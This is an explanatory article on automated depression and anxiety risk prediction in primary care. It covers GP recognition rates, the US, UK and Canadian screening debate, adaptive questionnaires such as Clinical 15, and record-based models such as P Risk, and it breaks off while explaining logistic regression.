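# Automated psychiatric risk prediction in primary care: public health aims and the risks of assessment by machine

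## Why most people with depression or anxiety are first seen in primary care

Automated psychiatric risk prediction uses software to estimate how likely a person is to have a mental disorder, or to develop one within a set time. The software may score a questionnaire, look for patterns in a medical record, analyse a voice recording, or talk with the patient and judge the answers. In primary care (general practice or family medicine, where patients bring any health problem without a referral), it mainly targets the common mental disorders, which are depression and the anxiety disorders. The public health aim is to find people whose illness nobody has noticed, cheaply enough to cover a whole population. The risks come from the software's mistakes and from what doctors, nurses and patients do with its output.

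Primary care is the obvious place to try automated risk prediction, because most people with depression or anxiety who see a doctor about it see a generalist. Interviewers for England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey question a sample of adults, whether or not they have ever sought help. In *Common mental health conditions*, Liubertiene, Sloman and colleagues report that in the 2023/4 round, 20.2% of adults, or about 9.4 million people, had a common mental disorder in the week before the interview. In *Mental health treatment and service use*, Clery, Morris and colleagues report from the same survey that 39.2% of those people had spoken with a general practitioner (GP) about a mental health problem in the past year. Only 2.3% had attended hospital as an outpatient for a mental health reason in the past three months, and 0.5% as an inpatient.

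Referral rules partly explain why most people with depression or anxiety are first seen in primary care. Under the British National Health Service of 1948, anyone could see a GP free of charge, and the GP decided who went on to a psychiatrist. GPs and mental hospitals also had separate managers and budgets (Hall, *Historical applications of the Goldberg and Huxley Pathway to Psychiatric Care Model*, 2024). Elsewhere, cost can keep people from seeking help at all. *The Goldberg–Huxley model of the pathway to psychiatric care* (Huxley, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed surveys from many countries and found that people in distress were less likely to consult anyone where health insurance did not cover mental illness or where private provision dominated, as in Brazil. Australians who saw private psychiatrists were about as ill as those in public outpatient care, but more of them had jobs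 and incomes of their own.

Visiting a GP also does not reveal that someone has a mental health problem. People go for coughs and repeat prescriptions as well as panic attacks, and a patient who is ashamed of having panic attacks can say they came about a cough. Stigma may be weakening. In the English survey, men with symptoms were about as likely as women with symptoms to be in treatment (43.3% against 46.7%), unlike in 2014, and Clery and colleagues suggest reduced stigma as one possible reason.

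Many patients with depression or anxiety see their GP about tiredness, poor sleep or unexplained aches, which are as much a part of these conditions as low mood. *The 'help' question doesn't help when screening for major depression* is a Swiss study of patients whose GPs were treating them for physical complaints, most often muscle and joint trouble. At the first consultation, 11.3% of the patients had major depression, and 9.5% had it a year later. During that year, 83.1% saw their GP again and 8.1% were referred to a psychiatrist or psychologist. Mental disorders are also more common among people with physical illnesses. In England, 32.9% of people with a limiting physical condition had a common mental disorder, compared with 12.6% of everyone else.

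There are also too few specialists to see most of these patients first. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts 13.5 specialised mental health workers for every 100,000 people worldwide, according to *WHO warns too many mental health systems still fall short*. Low-income countries have fewer than three and high-income countries more than 67. Nurses make up the largest share of these workers. Governments have responded by moving the work to generalists. In *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, a 2025 release carried by the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO reports that 71% of countries meet at least three of its five criteria for building mental health into primary care.

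### From the community to the psychiatric ward

In 1980 the psychiatrist David Goldberg and Peter Huxley, a lecturer in psychiatric social work, described the route to psychiatric care as five levels with a filter between each level and the next. They argued that psychiatry had based its idea of mental illness on hospital patients, who were a small and unusual minority of the people who were ill. The first filter is the patient's decision to consult a GP, which depends partly on how bad the symptoms are, how much stress the patient is under and what the patient has learned to do when ill. The second is whether the GP notices the disorder, and the third is whether the GP refers the patient to a psychiatrist. The fourth is the psychiatrist's decision whether to admit the patient to hospital, which depends partly on whether a bed is free.

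The table sets Goldberg and Huxley's original estimates beside the nearest equivalents from the English survey, with the survey's percentages applied to 1,000 adults.

| Level | Who decides | 1980 estimate, per 1,000 people in a year | England 2023/4, per 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has a disorder, in the community | | 250 | 202 (past week) |
| 2. Consults a GP for any reason | Patient | 230 | No figure |
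| 3. GP recognises the disorder | GP | 140 | 79 spoke with a GP about their mental health (past year) |
| 4. Reaches specialist care | GP | 17 | 5 hospital outpatients (past three months) |
| 5. Enters a psychiatric ward | Psychiatrist | | 1 (past three months) |

The two columns measure slightly different things. A depressed woman who saw her GP only about her back belongs at level 2 in the model, but she is not among the survey's 79, who had all raised or discussed a mental health problem. The survey's time windows also differ from row to row, so its last two figures would be larger over a full year. Still, in both columns the big drops come before anyone reaches a specialist. Even among adults with severe symptoms, 11.2% had spoken with a GP about their mental health in the past fortnight alone, while 6.7% reported contact with a psychiatrist among the community services they had used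 in the past year.

Huxley and colleagues now say that Goldberg and Huxley's figure of 230 for level 2 was optimistic, because it assumed that nearly everyone with a disorder sees a GP within a year. Later studies, which measured illness in the community and in the surgery at the same time, showed that people with more severe symptoms were up to twice as likely to consult as people with milder ones. In Huxley and colleagues' review of 31 papers, covering about 312,000 people, the same groups pass through the first filter more easily across countries. Women consult more than men, often at twice the rate. People who are divorced, widowed, single or out of work also consult more, and middle-aged people consult more than the young and the old. A system that assesses only patients who come to the surgery therefore starts with a selected population, however well it works.

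Some people now seek treatment without going through a GP. Adults in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a psychological treatment service that began in 2008. In 2023/4, 1.26 million people used it. Huxley and colleagues also write that hospital emergency departments have become the main way into British mental health services, though nobody planned this. These routes may help explain why more people with a common mental disorder in the survey were in treatment (44.6%) than had talked to a GP about their mental health in the past year (39.2%). Long-running prescriptions probably also account for some of the difference.

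That 44.6% is one measure of the treatment gap, the share of ill people who go without care. The gap appears much wider globally. FORUT's *World mental health today* reports the WHO's 2025 figure that only 9% of people with depression receive adequate treatment. The English figure counts any medication or therapy, adequate or not, so the true difference is smaller than it appears. In England, the share of people aged 16 to 74 with clinically significant symptoms who were in treatment rose from 24.4% in 2007 to 47.7% in 2023/4, mostly because more of them were taking medication.

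The size of the untreated half does not show how many people better detection would help. Two thirds of those with a current disorder (66.5%) said that a professional had at some point diagnosed them with a common mental disorder, so many of the untreated are already known to a professional. The survey also measures symptoms, which are only a proxy for need. Clery and colleagues point out that it includes mild conditions that will pass on their own, and that it counts a person who starts treatment the week after the interview as untreated.

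### How often GPs recognise depression

Researchers usually measure recognition by asking the GP for an opinion on each patient, having someone else give the same patient a diagnostic interview, and comparing the results. This reference interview, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), covers the official criteria for each disorder in a set order. Two numbers describe the accuracy of the GP's opinions, and the same numbers can be used for a questionnaire or software. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who are correctly identified as having it, and specificity is the share of people without it who are correctly identified as not having it.

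The standard figures for how well GPs recognise depression come from Mitchell, Vaze and Rao's *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009). They found 118 studies of GPs' unaided diagnoses and analysed the 41 that checked those diagnoses against an interview, covering 50,371 patients. GPs identified 47.3% of the depressed patients but recorded depression in the notes of only 33.6%. In the 19 studies with data on both missed cases and false positives, GPs correctly identified 50.1% of patients with depression (sensitivity) and 81.3% of those without it (specificity).

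GPs both miss depression and diagnose it in people who don't have it. The second error gets less attention because people tend to quote the sensitivity and leave out the specificity. On these figures, among 100 ordinary patients, a GP correctly identifies 10 people with depression, misses 10 and wrongly identifies 15. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, was 42.0%. A tool that only made GPs more suspicious would therefore reduce missed cases but increase false positives.

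If a GP notices a patient's depression but doesn't record it, software that learns from medical records will be trained on that patient as someone without depression. Other studies report similarly low recording rates. In a Dutch trial, *Effectiveness of a tailored implementation programme to improve recognition, diagnosis and treatment*, GPs providing usual care recognised and documented 31% of patients with anxiety or depression. A programme tailored to the obstacles in each practice raised that to 42%. Antidepressant prescribing hardly changed (12% and 13%), and the rise in referrals from 5% to 8% could have been due to chance.

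Primary care doctors see a lot of depression but miss half of it, partly because a consultation lasts minutes and the complaint that the patient came with takes up most of them. Patients with serious physical disease have even more to discuss. In *Factors associated with general practitioners' awareness of depression in primary care patients*, GPs were aware of depressive symptoms in only 35.0% of the heart failure patients who had scored positive for them on a questionnaire. Training varies as well. According to *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis*, German GPs need no psychiatric training to qualify in their specialty, though they must complete 80 hours in basic psychosomatic care.

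But GPs usually see a patient more than once, and Mitchell and colleagues found that accuracy improved when researchers followed the GPs' diagnoses over 3 to 12 months. Comparing one consultation with one interview therefore understates how accurate GPs are.

The other usual explanation is that many cases are mild. The English survey uses the Clinical Interview Schedule – Revised, a structured interview, and a computer algorithm derives diagnoses from the answers. A score of 12 or more indicates symptoms that a GP should recognise, and a score of 18 or more indicates symptoms severe enough to need treatment. In the survey, 18.3% of adults scored 12 or more, but nearly half of them scored below 18. Most of this milder group did not meet the criteria for any specific disorder and were placed in a residual category, the largest in the survey. A GP who talks to such a patient and does not record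 depression is arguably not making a mistake.

*Factors contributing to the recognition of anxiety and depression in general practice*, a Dutch study of 444 patients, found no association between the measured severity of anxiety or depression and whether the GP recognised it. Recognition was associated with whether patients felt they needed psychological care (the odds were 2.5 times as high if they did), how distressed they were, and how confident the GP was at identifying depression. This suggests that GPs respond largely to what patients ask for. They can easily miss a severely depressed patient who thinks nothing can be done or that the problem is physical, however long the appointment.

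### What becomes of the missed cases

Kessler, Bennewith and colleagues (2002), in *Detection of depression and anxiety in primary care*, followed up patients of one Bristol practice after three years. Of the 179 they managed to interview, 88 had scored as depressed or anxious on a questionnaire in the original study, and GPs had diagnosed only 34 of those at the time. GPs diagnosed 22 of the other 54 over the next three years. Another 16 were never diagnosed and were no longer unwell at follow-up. The remaining 16 still had undiagnosed symptoms, and 12 of them, or 14% of the 88, were clinically ill on a fuller interview or limited by their symptoms in daily life.

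A failure rate of one in seven is much lower than one in two, and Kessler and colleagues thought it closer to GPs' own impression of their work. The true rate may be higher. The study was small, and the researchers did not follow up another 43 patients whose depression or anxiety the GPs had missed. Those 43 were more likely to have changed practice than the patients who were followed up, so they may have had less chance of a later diagnosis.

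Larger studies confirm that many people recover untreated, but their estimates of how fast differ. Whiteford and colleagues, in *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (2013), estimated that among adults in primary care 23% of untreated cases remit within three months, 32% within six and 53% within a year. A later meta-analysis of 16 trials, *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?*, put remission within 12 weeks at only 12.5%. Much of the difference arises because all 16 trials measured people on waiting lists for treatment, who Whiteford and colleagues had found remit less often than primary care patients. The higher figures are probably the better guide for cases that a GP has missed, though they may not hold for severe depression.

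Among untreated patients, those who want care have more severe depression, on average, than those who do not. van Beljouw, Verhaak and colleagues (2010), in *The course of untreated anxiety and depression*, followed 594 Dutch primary care patients who met the criteria for a disorder in a diagnostic interview. Of these, 263 had not consulted anyone about a mental problem. Some did not think they had one, and their average depression score was 15.7 on a scale that runs to 84. Others knew that something was wrong but wanted no help, and they averaged 22.0. The remaining 124 wanted care but were not getting it, and their average of 28.6 was almost the same as the 29.0 among patients in treatment.

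So a little under half of the untreated patients were as ill as the treated patients and would have welcomed help, while the rest were less ill and had not asked for help. A symptom-based test will flag people from both groups. Trials are better than surveys for finding out whether flagging them improves their health.

### Screening, diagnosis and risk prediction

The most widely used tests are short questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) covers nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. Patients rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3). The total runs from 0 to 27, and 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. That cutoff dates from a first study in which only 41 of the 580 patients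 had major depression. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way with seven symptoms of anxiety, such as uncontrollable worry. Its total runs from 0 to 21, and the usual cutoff is also 10, though some services use 8. Neither questionnaire identifies the cause of a symptom. For example, someone with heart failure can score several points on the PHQ-9 for tiredness and broken sleep caused by the heart failure.

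A PHQ-9 score can be used in three different tasks, which makes them easy to confuse. One is screening, which means testing people who have not sought help for a condition to find those who may have it. For example, a practice might give the form to everyone in the waiting room, and a man who has come about his back might score 12. At this point, the practice knows only that somebody should talk to him.

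A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that a patient has depression. To make it, the clinician has to ask about things that are not on the screening form, such as how long the patient has felt this way, whether they have recently lost someone, how much they drink, and whether they have ever had a manic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder and a different treatment. A false alarm in screening leads only to this conversation, provided that it takes place, whereas a false diagnosis can lead to medication and stays in the patient's record.

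Risk prediction gives the man a probability instead of a yes or no, such as a 40% chance that he meets the criteria for depression today or a 15% chance that he will have an episode within a year. It can draw on his age, past prescriptions and earlier visits as well as his score. Somebody still has to choose the probability at which the practice will act. A prediction about the coming year is also harder to check than a diagnosis, which a reference interview can test within days. Whether this one man becomes depressed cannot show if the 15% was right. Researchers would have to follow a large number of patients with the same estimate for the full year to see whether about 15 in every 100 become depressed.

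## The case for screening everyone, and the case against

The public health argument for screening every adult has five premises: depression and anxiety are common and disabling, doctors miss many cases, treatments work, they work better when started earlier, and many people stay ill mainly because nobody has asked them the right questions. If all five are true, a practice that gives every patient a questionnaire will find people who would otherwise have stayed ill, and many of them will get better.

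Automated screening takes almost no staff time. If a member of staff instead spends five minutes giving each patient the PHQ-9, adding up the score and entering it in the record, screening 100,000 adults takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five people working full time for a year. Software can send the form to patients' phones, score it and file the result, so a health service can repeat the screening as often as it likes. A model that reads existing medical records doesn't even need patients to fill in a form.

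A clinician still needs to talk to the people who screen positive. Agarwal and Lang (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, calculate that if 11% of adults have major depression, the PHQ-9 will flag 22 in every 100, 13 of them wrongly. Screening 100,000 adults would therefore lead to 22,000 conversations. At 20 minutes each, they would take clinicians about 7,300 hours, nearly as many as the software saved, though the hours saved were not clinicians' hours.

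### Testing the premises

In 1968 J. M. G. Wilson, a British government doctor, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, gave the WHO ten criteria for deciding which diseases health services should screen for. Screening bodies still use versions of their list. The table applies the list to depression.

| Wilson and Jungner's criterion | Does depression meet it? |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Yes |
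| An accepted treatment exists | Yes, though few trials tested it only on people found by screening |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | In some places |
| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Doubtful |
| A suitable test exists | Disputed, because of false positives |
| The public finds the test acceptable | Partly; many people don't return questionnaires |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | Only partly, especially for mild cases |
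| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Less so for mild cases |
| The cost is reasonable beside other medical spending | Disputed |
| Screening continues over time | Possible, but nobody knows the best interval |

Both sides agree that depression is common and disabling. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, reports in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) that 7.8% of US adults had a major depressive episode in 2019, and 5.3% had one that caused severe impairment.

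The evidence that doctors miss many cases is also strong, at least for a single visit. According to the USPSTF, the PHQ-9 at its usual cutoff has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% for major depression. GPs' unaided judgment has a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of about 81%. So the questionnaire finds many more cases than GPs do, with slightly fewer false alarms among people who are well.

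Thombs and Ziegelstein (2017), in *Primary care doctors should not screen their patients for depression*, reply that depression is unsuitable for screening. Successful screening programmes look for diseases that people cannot yet feel, such as early cancers, but people do feel the symptoms of depression, so a doctor can often find it by asking. Thombs and Ziegelstein want better training for doctors instead. That is reasonable in principle, but doctors have had a long time to get better at recognising depression, and even the tailored Dutch programme described earlier left most cases unrecognised or unrecorded.

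Treatments work on average, though the benefits are smaller in primary care than elsewhere. The USPSTF found that psychotherapy reduced depressive symptoms by 0.72 standard deviations across 385 studies, but by only 0.42 in the 59 studies of primary care patients. Fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, reduced them by 0.23. People found by screening may benefit less. *Universal Depression Screening to Improve Depression Outcomes in Primary Care*, a commentary on the US and Canadian guidelines, notes that they often have milder symptoms than people who seek help, and less motivation to follow treatment. Antidepressants work better in severe depression. Treatment also has risks. In trials of newer antidepressants among adults up to 65, 0.7% of those on the drug attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of those on placebo.

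The weakest premise in the case for screening is that earlier treatment works better. Screening would turn up many people with mild or "subthreshold" depression (too few symptoms for a diagnosis). The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS, has looked three times for evidence that treating such people prevents worse depression later. Its 2014 review found some benefit over up to a year. Its *Screening for depression in adults* (2020) found no good evidence of a benefit beyond two years. Its *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), an "evidence map" that surveys how much research exists, found no study comparing the long-term results of treatment for mild cases found by screening with those for mild cases found in other ways.

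Figures in the 2026 map also show why prevention is hard to demonstrate. People with subthreshold depression are about three times as likely as people without symptoms to develop a more severe depressive disorder, but some studies suggest that only 10% to 12% of them do. Even a perfect preventive treatment for 100 such people would spare only about 12 a worse illness, although it might make the others feel better.

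### Whether measurement is the bottleneck

Thombs and Ziegelstein describe a Dutch study in which screening led few people into treatment, which suggests that measurement is not the main obstacle. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,687 primary care patients at high risk of depression, with a letter from their GP. Of these, 780 returned it, 226 screened positive, and 17 started treatment for depression. An antidepressant produces one extra improvement for every seven or eight people who take it. If these 17 benefited at a similar rate, about two would be better off.

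Britain tried something similar nationally from 2006 to 2013, when the NHS paid practices to screen patients with heart disease or diabetes for depression. Researchers estimated that practices screened 976 patients for each new diagnosis and 687 for each new antidepressant prescription. Depression is common in these patients, so the low number of new diagnoses suggests that practices already knew about most cases or did little about the scores.

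Results can be better where the health service follows people up. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 map cites a study of more than 60,000 people who took a depression screen. About 7% had raised symptoms or suicidal thoughts, and within eight weeks 70% of those had received an antidepressant, a referral or some other follow-up. The study can't show whether they became healthier, but it does show that positive screens can lead to follow-up. A lack of measurement can therefore be what limits care, but mainly in places that already have the staff to respond.

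Most practices are short of time. Thombs and Ziegelstein cite a study of US primary care in which 17% of visits that included depression screening lasted more than half an hour, compared with 6% of other visits. They also cite an estimate that, by 1996, an American primary care doctor would have needed seven to eight hours a day just to provide all the preventive care the USPSTF recommended. Software can take over the scoring and paperwork, but a doctor who learns that a patient is suicidal will still need half an hour with that patient.

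### What the official bodies recommend

The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression, including pregnant women and older people. The recommendation covers people aged 19 or over who have no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognisable signs of depression. Its B grade reflects "moderate certainty" of a "moderate net benefit". Most insurers in the United States must cover any service graded A or B without charging the patient. The Task Force says that people who screen positive need further assessment and, where appropriate, treatment. A separate recommendation covers anxiety.

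The Task Force found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk. It had only one screening trial, which followed 443 patients for two weeks after they had screened positive for depression. Asking them about suicide made no significant difference to suicidal thoughts. Treatment trials were not encouraging either. In one trial of 18,882 adults at raised risk, those offered a short online course in coping skills had a rate of suicide attempts about 29% higher than those who received usual care (hazard ratio 1.29).

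The two positions are awkward to combine in practice, because a clinic that screens for depression with the PHQ-9 also asks every patient it screens about suicidal thoughts.

The UK National Screening Committee recommends against screening adults for depression, and its *Depression* gives four reasons. The test would wrongly identify many people as depressed. It is uncertain whether screening would reduce the harm that depression does. Nobody knows whether treating milder depression prevents severe depression in the long term. It is also unclear how well the NHS identifies and manages depression now.

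The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care agrees with its British equivalent. Its *Depression in Adults (update)*, published in 2025, recommends against giving all adults, including those at raised risk, a questionnaire with a cutoff score. The recommendation is rated strong even though the evidence is rated as very low certainty. Agarwal and Lang, one of whom led the Canadian guideline, defend it by arguing that the benefits are unproven, while the false positives and lost clinic time are predictable.

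None of these bodies objects to asking patients about their mood, but the British and Canadian bodies oppose testing people when there is no reason to worry about them. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, tells professionals to be alert to depression, particularly in people who have had it before or who have a disabling physical illness. It suggests asking people who may be depressed two questions, one about feeling down and one about loss of interest. The Canadian recommendation does not apply to patients whose doctor already suspects depression.

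### Whether trials of screening plus extra care count

The US and Canadian panels disagree largely because they asked different questions of the same literature. *Universal Depression Screening to Improve Depression Outcomes in Primary Care* traces the disagreement to the US recommendation of 2016 and the Canadian one of 2013. The Canadian reviewers wanted trials that compared routine screening with no screening, and found none they would accept. The US reviewers also accepted trials in which every patient filled in a questionnaire but only some doctors saw the results. In most of these trials, those doctors also got extra help, such as training or a nurse to follow patients up.

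The USPSTF's 2023 recommendation draws on 17 trials with 18,437 participants. Only four had an unscreened control group. After about six months, depression was less common in the intervention groups (odds ratio 0.60, from eight trials). If 20% of a control group were depressed at that point, about 13% of the intervention group would be. People who had symptoms at the start were more likely to recover in the intervention groups (odds ratio 1.58, also from eight trials). Average symptom scores did not clearly improve.

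Thombs and Ziegelstein object that most of these trials cannot show whether screening helps. They say that a proper trial must assign patients to groups at random before anyone is screened, and must offer the same treatment to depressed patients in both groups, however they were identified. Otherwise, better treatment could explain the whole improvement. For example, if one group gets a questionnaire and a specialist nurse, the other gets neither, and the first group does better, the nurse might have achieved the same result by treating only the patients whom doctors had already recognised. They report that only two of the 13 trials that the USPSTF had described as screening trials separated the effect of screening from that of treatment. One found no improvement and the other had equivocal results.

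Stevermer and Cronk (2026) give the Task Force's side in an editorial opposing Agarwal and Lang's. Stevermer was a Task Force member at the time. They accept that including the disputed trials changes the question slightly, from whether screening improves health to whether sending the results to clinicians does, with or without extra support. But they consider this a pragmatic choice, and the Task Force did not think it made the evidence less certain. A questionnaire that no clinician sees could hardly help anyone, so a trial that withholds the results from half of the doctors tests an important part of screening. The Task Force also recommends follow-up care along with the questionnaire, so trials of the two together are relevant to its advice.

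Both sides have a point, because they are answering different practical questions. The US trials are very useful to a health service that plans to introduce questionnaires and specialist nurses together. They are much less useful to one that already has the nurses and is deciding whether to add questionnaires, or to one that buys scoring software and changes nothing else. The USPSTF itself lists the effect of screening apart from other support as a question that needs more research.

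The two panels also relied on trials of different kinds of patients. According to Stevermer and Cronk, the latest Canadian review used three trials with 3,804 participants, who were new mothers in Hong Kong, people with osteoarthritis and people with recent heart trouble. It found no significant improvement in mental health or quality of life. Only the Hong Kong trial also appears in the US review, because the US reviewers thought the arthritis and heart patients were too unlike ordinary primary care patients. Yet seven of the 17 US trials recruited only pregnant women or new mothers, and 93% of all participants were women. Neither set of trials provides much evidence about middle-aged men who see a doctor for a physical complaint such as back pain.

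The remaining disagreement is about how much proof a programme needs. The US panel is willing to infer that screening should help because the test detects depression and treatment relieves it. *Universal Depression Screening to Improve Depression Outcomes in Primary Care* notes that the panel reasoned the same way about type 2 diabetes, for which the two long-term trials of screening had shown no reduction in deaths. The UK criteria require randomised trials showing that screening itself reduces illness or death, which Wilson and Jungner's original list did not. The UK committee also asks whether existing care is good enough to build on. The US panel does not consider cost.

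Neither side has much evidence about harm. Only one of the US screening trials, with 462 new mothers, was designed to measure harms, and it reported none. The other trials showed no sign that screening made patients worse. Thombs, Markham and colleagues (2023), in *Screening for depression and anxiety in general practice*, nevertheless argue that the US recommendations will expose patients to unnecessary harm. Thombs and Ziegelstein point to drug side effects in people who gain nothing from the drug, and to the effect of telling people they have a mental illness when they had not been worried. These harms are plausible, but most trials were not designed to detect them.

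### The studies in the 2026 evidence map

Reviewers for the UK map searched for research published between August 2019 and September 2025. They checked 3,821 records and included three studies of whether screening reduces illness or death.

The largest study comes from Taiwan. It is a "target trial emulation", meaning that researchers used existing records to imitate a randomised trial that nobody had run. They took 4,972,228 adults aged 40 or over who had attended a health check-up that included two questions about depression, and compared them with the same number who had not yet had a check-up. The study covered 2013 to 2019, and average follow-up was 4.1 years for the screened group and 3.2 for the others.

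Screened people started treatment for depression at a 63% higher rate than unscreened people (hazard ratio 1.63), and their rate of psychiatric hospitalisation was 7% lower (hazard ratio 0.93). Screening was not associated with suicide overall, but among people aged 65 or over, the screened group had a higher risk of suicide.

The increase in treatment is large enough to be convincing, although most people who screened positive still did not get treated. The fall in hospitalisation is less convincing because people who go for check-ups tend to look after their health in other ways, and statistical adjustment can only remove differences that appear in the records. The check-up also included more than the two questions, so this study, too, cannot separate the effect of screening from that of the rest of the package. For the same reasons, the suicide finding in older people warrants investigation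 but is not evidence that screening caused any deaths.

The CODIACS-QoL trial avoids these problems because it assigned people to groups at random. Its 1,500 American participants had survived a heart attack or a similar emergency and had no history of depression. One group received no screening. A second completed the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts), and the researchers told their doctors about positive results. A third group had the same screening, and those who screened positive were also offered organised treatment for depression.

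Neither giving doctors the results nor offering treatment made a difference. Over 18 months, quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length and quality of life, fell by 0.06 in all three groups. The unscreened group averaged 339 days free of depression, compared with 351 in the group whose doctors received the results and 343 in the group offered treatment. Death rates were 3.6%, 5.2% and 4.6% respectively, and the differences were not significant.

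This trial is the best evidence in the map against screening, but it does not rule out a benefit to a few people. The final PHQ-8 scores averaged about 3.6 out of 24 in every group, so most participants had little depression to treat. If screening had uncovered depression in one participant in ten, and treatment had lowered each of their scores by three points, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.3 points. With about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The trial does make a large benefit across all heart patients unlikely.

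The third study covered 531 stroke patients at 12 Dutch hospitals. Six weeks after the stroke, half of the hospitals offered a consultation with a specialist nurse, who screened patients for emotional and cognitive problems, advised them on managing these problems, and referred them if needed. A year later, the patients at these hospitals scored slightly higher on one measure of quality of life (0.831 against 0.788), but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter to patients. Depression scores did not differ significantly, and neither did participation in society, the trial's main outcome.

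### Whether either body has moved

The UK still recommends against screening, based on the 2020 review. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 map advised against commissioning a fuller review for now and recommended archiving the topic until evidence appears that is likely to affect the decision.

The US recommendation also stands, but the panel behind it has changed. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed its chair and vice chair and in September 2026 appointed eight new members, half of the panel, as Reuters reported in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), the panel met on November 19 and 20 to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. It discussed depression during and after pregnancy, but AcademyHealth does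 not list depression screening for adults in general among the topics. Members also proposed a working group on cost-effectiveness. If the panel began to count costs in its grades, its method would be closer to the British one, and the clinician time needed to follow up positive screens would weigh against its current recommendation.

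## Predicting risk from questionnaires and medical records

The simplest automated system sends patients a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 before a visit, scores the answers and alerts the doctor to a high total. The system doesn't learn from data, so it is as accurate as the paper form. It can fail in practice because some patients never fill in the form and some doctors see patients without having looked at the result. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) raises the second problem with screening software such as VitalSign6, which works outside the consultation.

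### Questionnaires that choose the next question

A fixed form asks everyone the same questions, including ones whose answers are easy to guess from the earlier ones. A computerised adaptive test chooses each question in the light of the answers so far. Most such tests rely on item response theory, which places patients and questions on the same scale of severity. In its simplest form, the probability that a patient with severity θ answers yes to a question is

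P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the severity at which half of patients say yes, and a is how sharply the question separates people above that point from people below it. For example, b is low for a question about feeling down and high for one about planning suicide. An answer is most informative when the software can't predict it, which is when P(yes) is close to one half. So the software starts with a question of middling severity, updates its estimate of θ after each answer, picks the most informative question to ask next, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. Questions with four possible answers, like those in the PHQ-9, need a longer formula but work the same way.

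The method assumes that a and b are the same for everyone. Tiredness caused by heart failure breaks that assumption, and an adaptive test with only five questions has fewer chances to correct the resulting error.

*A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* describes a simpler adaptive questionnaire for general practice, built by the German research group POKAL. The tool, Clinical 15, takes 15 questions from the PHQ-9, a short wellbeing index (the WHO-5) and a questionnaire about disability in daily life (the WHODAS 2.0). Patients answer the five most informative questions first, and only about a quarter needed the other ten. The doctor then sees a traffic light, which is red or green if the software estimates a more than 67% chance that its result is correct, and yellow otherwise.

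The group tested the tool on 581 people, 90 of whom had a depressive disorder according to a SCID interview. It correctly identified 87.8% of the depressed participants and 89.0% of the others. The average of those two figures, the balanced accuracy, was 88.4%, compared with 83.7% for the PHQ-9 in the same people. A green light was correct more often than a red one. Of the 324 people who got a green light, 320 were not depressed, and 55 of the 78 who got a red light were depressed. The other 179, nearly a third of the sample, got a yellow light.

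Clinical 15 will probably do less well in an ordinary practice. The participants included psychiatric outpatients and volunteers as well as GPs' patients, and 59.6% of the depressed participants were already taking psychiatric medication, so many of their cases had already been recognised. The group also selected Clinical 15 as the best of nine basic models using data from these same people, which tends to overstate the chosen model's performance, and has not yet tested it on patients elsewhere. It is planning a randomised trial. A model that used only blood tests had a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and adding blood tests and heart rate measurements to the questions did not help.

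### Building a model from medical records

Other models estimate risk from the patient's electronic health record, which holds diagnoses, prescriptions, visits, test results and notes, so the patient doesn't have to answer any questions. One of the best-tested examples from general practice is P Risk, which predicts psychosis (illness with hallucinations or delusions) rather than depression. Sullivan, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, tested it on the records of about 1.6 million patients at 727 UK practices.

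The researchers first choose a population and a start date. P Risk covers patients who have had a consultation or prescription for a mental health problem other than psychosis. This group is broad, and for 65.5% of them the first such consultation was about smoking. Follow-up began with the first consultation after 1 January 2010. The researchers excluded anyone with a record of psychosis before that consultation or in the year after it. They also required at least five years of records, which nobody could check on the start date. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may have removed some young people, who move house more often. Psychosis often begins in youth, so these patients are among the most important for the model to cover.

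The next step is to define the outcome, which for P Risk was a diagnosis of psychosis in GP or hospital records, or a prescription for an antipsychotic at a dose that doctors rarely use for anything else. Of the 4,790 cases the researchers found, 2,736 appeared only in the GP data, 1,119 only in the hospital data and 935 in both. A team with only the hospital data would have counted more than half of the cases as healthy.

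The researchers then turn each record into a row of numbers, called predictors. P Risk uses age, sex, ethnicity, local deprivation, smoking, substance misuse, suicidal behaviour, consultations and prescriptions for depression or anxiety, and the total number of consultations. Gaps in the records cause problems at this stage, because a patient whose GP never asked about drinking has the same record as one who doesn't drink.

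### From a record to a probability

Logistic regression is the standard way to combine the predictors. It multiplies each predictor x by a weight b and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

It then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The software chooses the weights that make the known outcomes of past patients as probable as possible. With dozens of predictors, some will match the outcome by chance. Many models therefore add a penalty for large weights, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors towards zero or removes those predictors.

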